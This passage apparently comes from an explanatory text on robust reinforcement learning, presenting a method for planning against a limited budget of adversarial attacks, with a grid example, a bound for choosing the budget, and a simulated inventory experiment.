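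Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, show how to plan against such a budget. They add the number of attacks left, d, to the agent's state. On a grid where moves have certain results, the value of a state is:

V(s, d) = max over a of min [ r(s, a) + V(s′, d), r(s, b) + V(s″, d − 1) ]

In the first term, the attacker waits, and the agent's action a leads to s′ with the budget unchanged. In the second, the attacker takes its most harmful action b, which leads to s″ and uses up one attack. When d is zero, only the first term applies. The designer calculates the values backwards from the last step.

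With a budget of one attack on the cliff grid, the agent plans to take the middle route. An attack in the start cell would bring its total cost to 113, which no route can prevent. If the agent leaves the start cell safely, a later attack on the middle route can waste only two moves, whereas one on the edge route could bring the total to 124. Once the attack has happened, the agent takes the edge route because it knows that no more attacks are coming, whereas an agent with a fixed κ does not become less cautious after an attack.

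This works only if the agent notices each attack after it happens. Mannor and colleagues also study a version in which neither side can adapt as events unfold, and prove that finding the best policy for it is NP-hard in general. The version with observable attacks is much easier to solve. On the cliff grid, a budget of one attack only doubles the number of states, from 48 to 96.

A designer with a reliable estimate of the attack rate can convert it into a budget. If attacks are independent and m is their expected number, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is no more than:

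m + (1/3) log(1/δ) [ 1 + √(1 + 18m / log(1/δ)) ]

For 100 steps at an attack rate of 0.01 per step, m is 1. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4.6, so a budget of four attacks is enough at least 95% of the time. If the attacker chooses when to attack, the designer needs another basis for the budget, such as the number of intrusions possible before an operator notices and shuts off access.

Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock each day for 100 days. On randomly chosen days, unusually many customers arrived at once. The tests compared different budgets at three rush rates, with 100,000 simulated runs. A budget close to the expected number of rushes did about as well as the best policy given the true rate. Assuming no rushes, or a possible rush every day, gave worse results.

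The researchers varied the setting while holding the true rate fixed, which is close to the test still missing for κ. The setting that roughly matched the true rate did well. But the rushes came at random, so the simulation did not test the method against an attacker who waits for the worst moment.

A budget can also be too pessimistic, because the agent plans as if the attacker will use it whenever an attack would do harm. If an attack comes in only one episode out of ten, a budget of one attack per episode allows for ten times as many attacks as occur. The designer can instead set a single budget for all ten episodes and carry the unused part forward, as long as the agent keeps count of attacks from one episode to the next.
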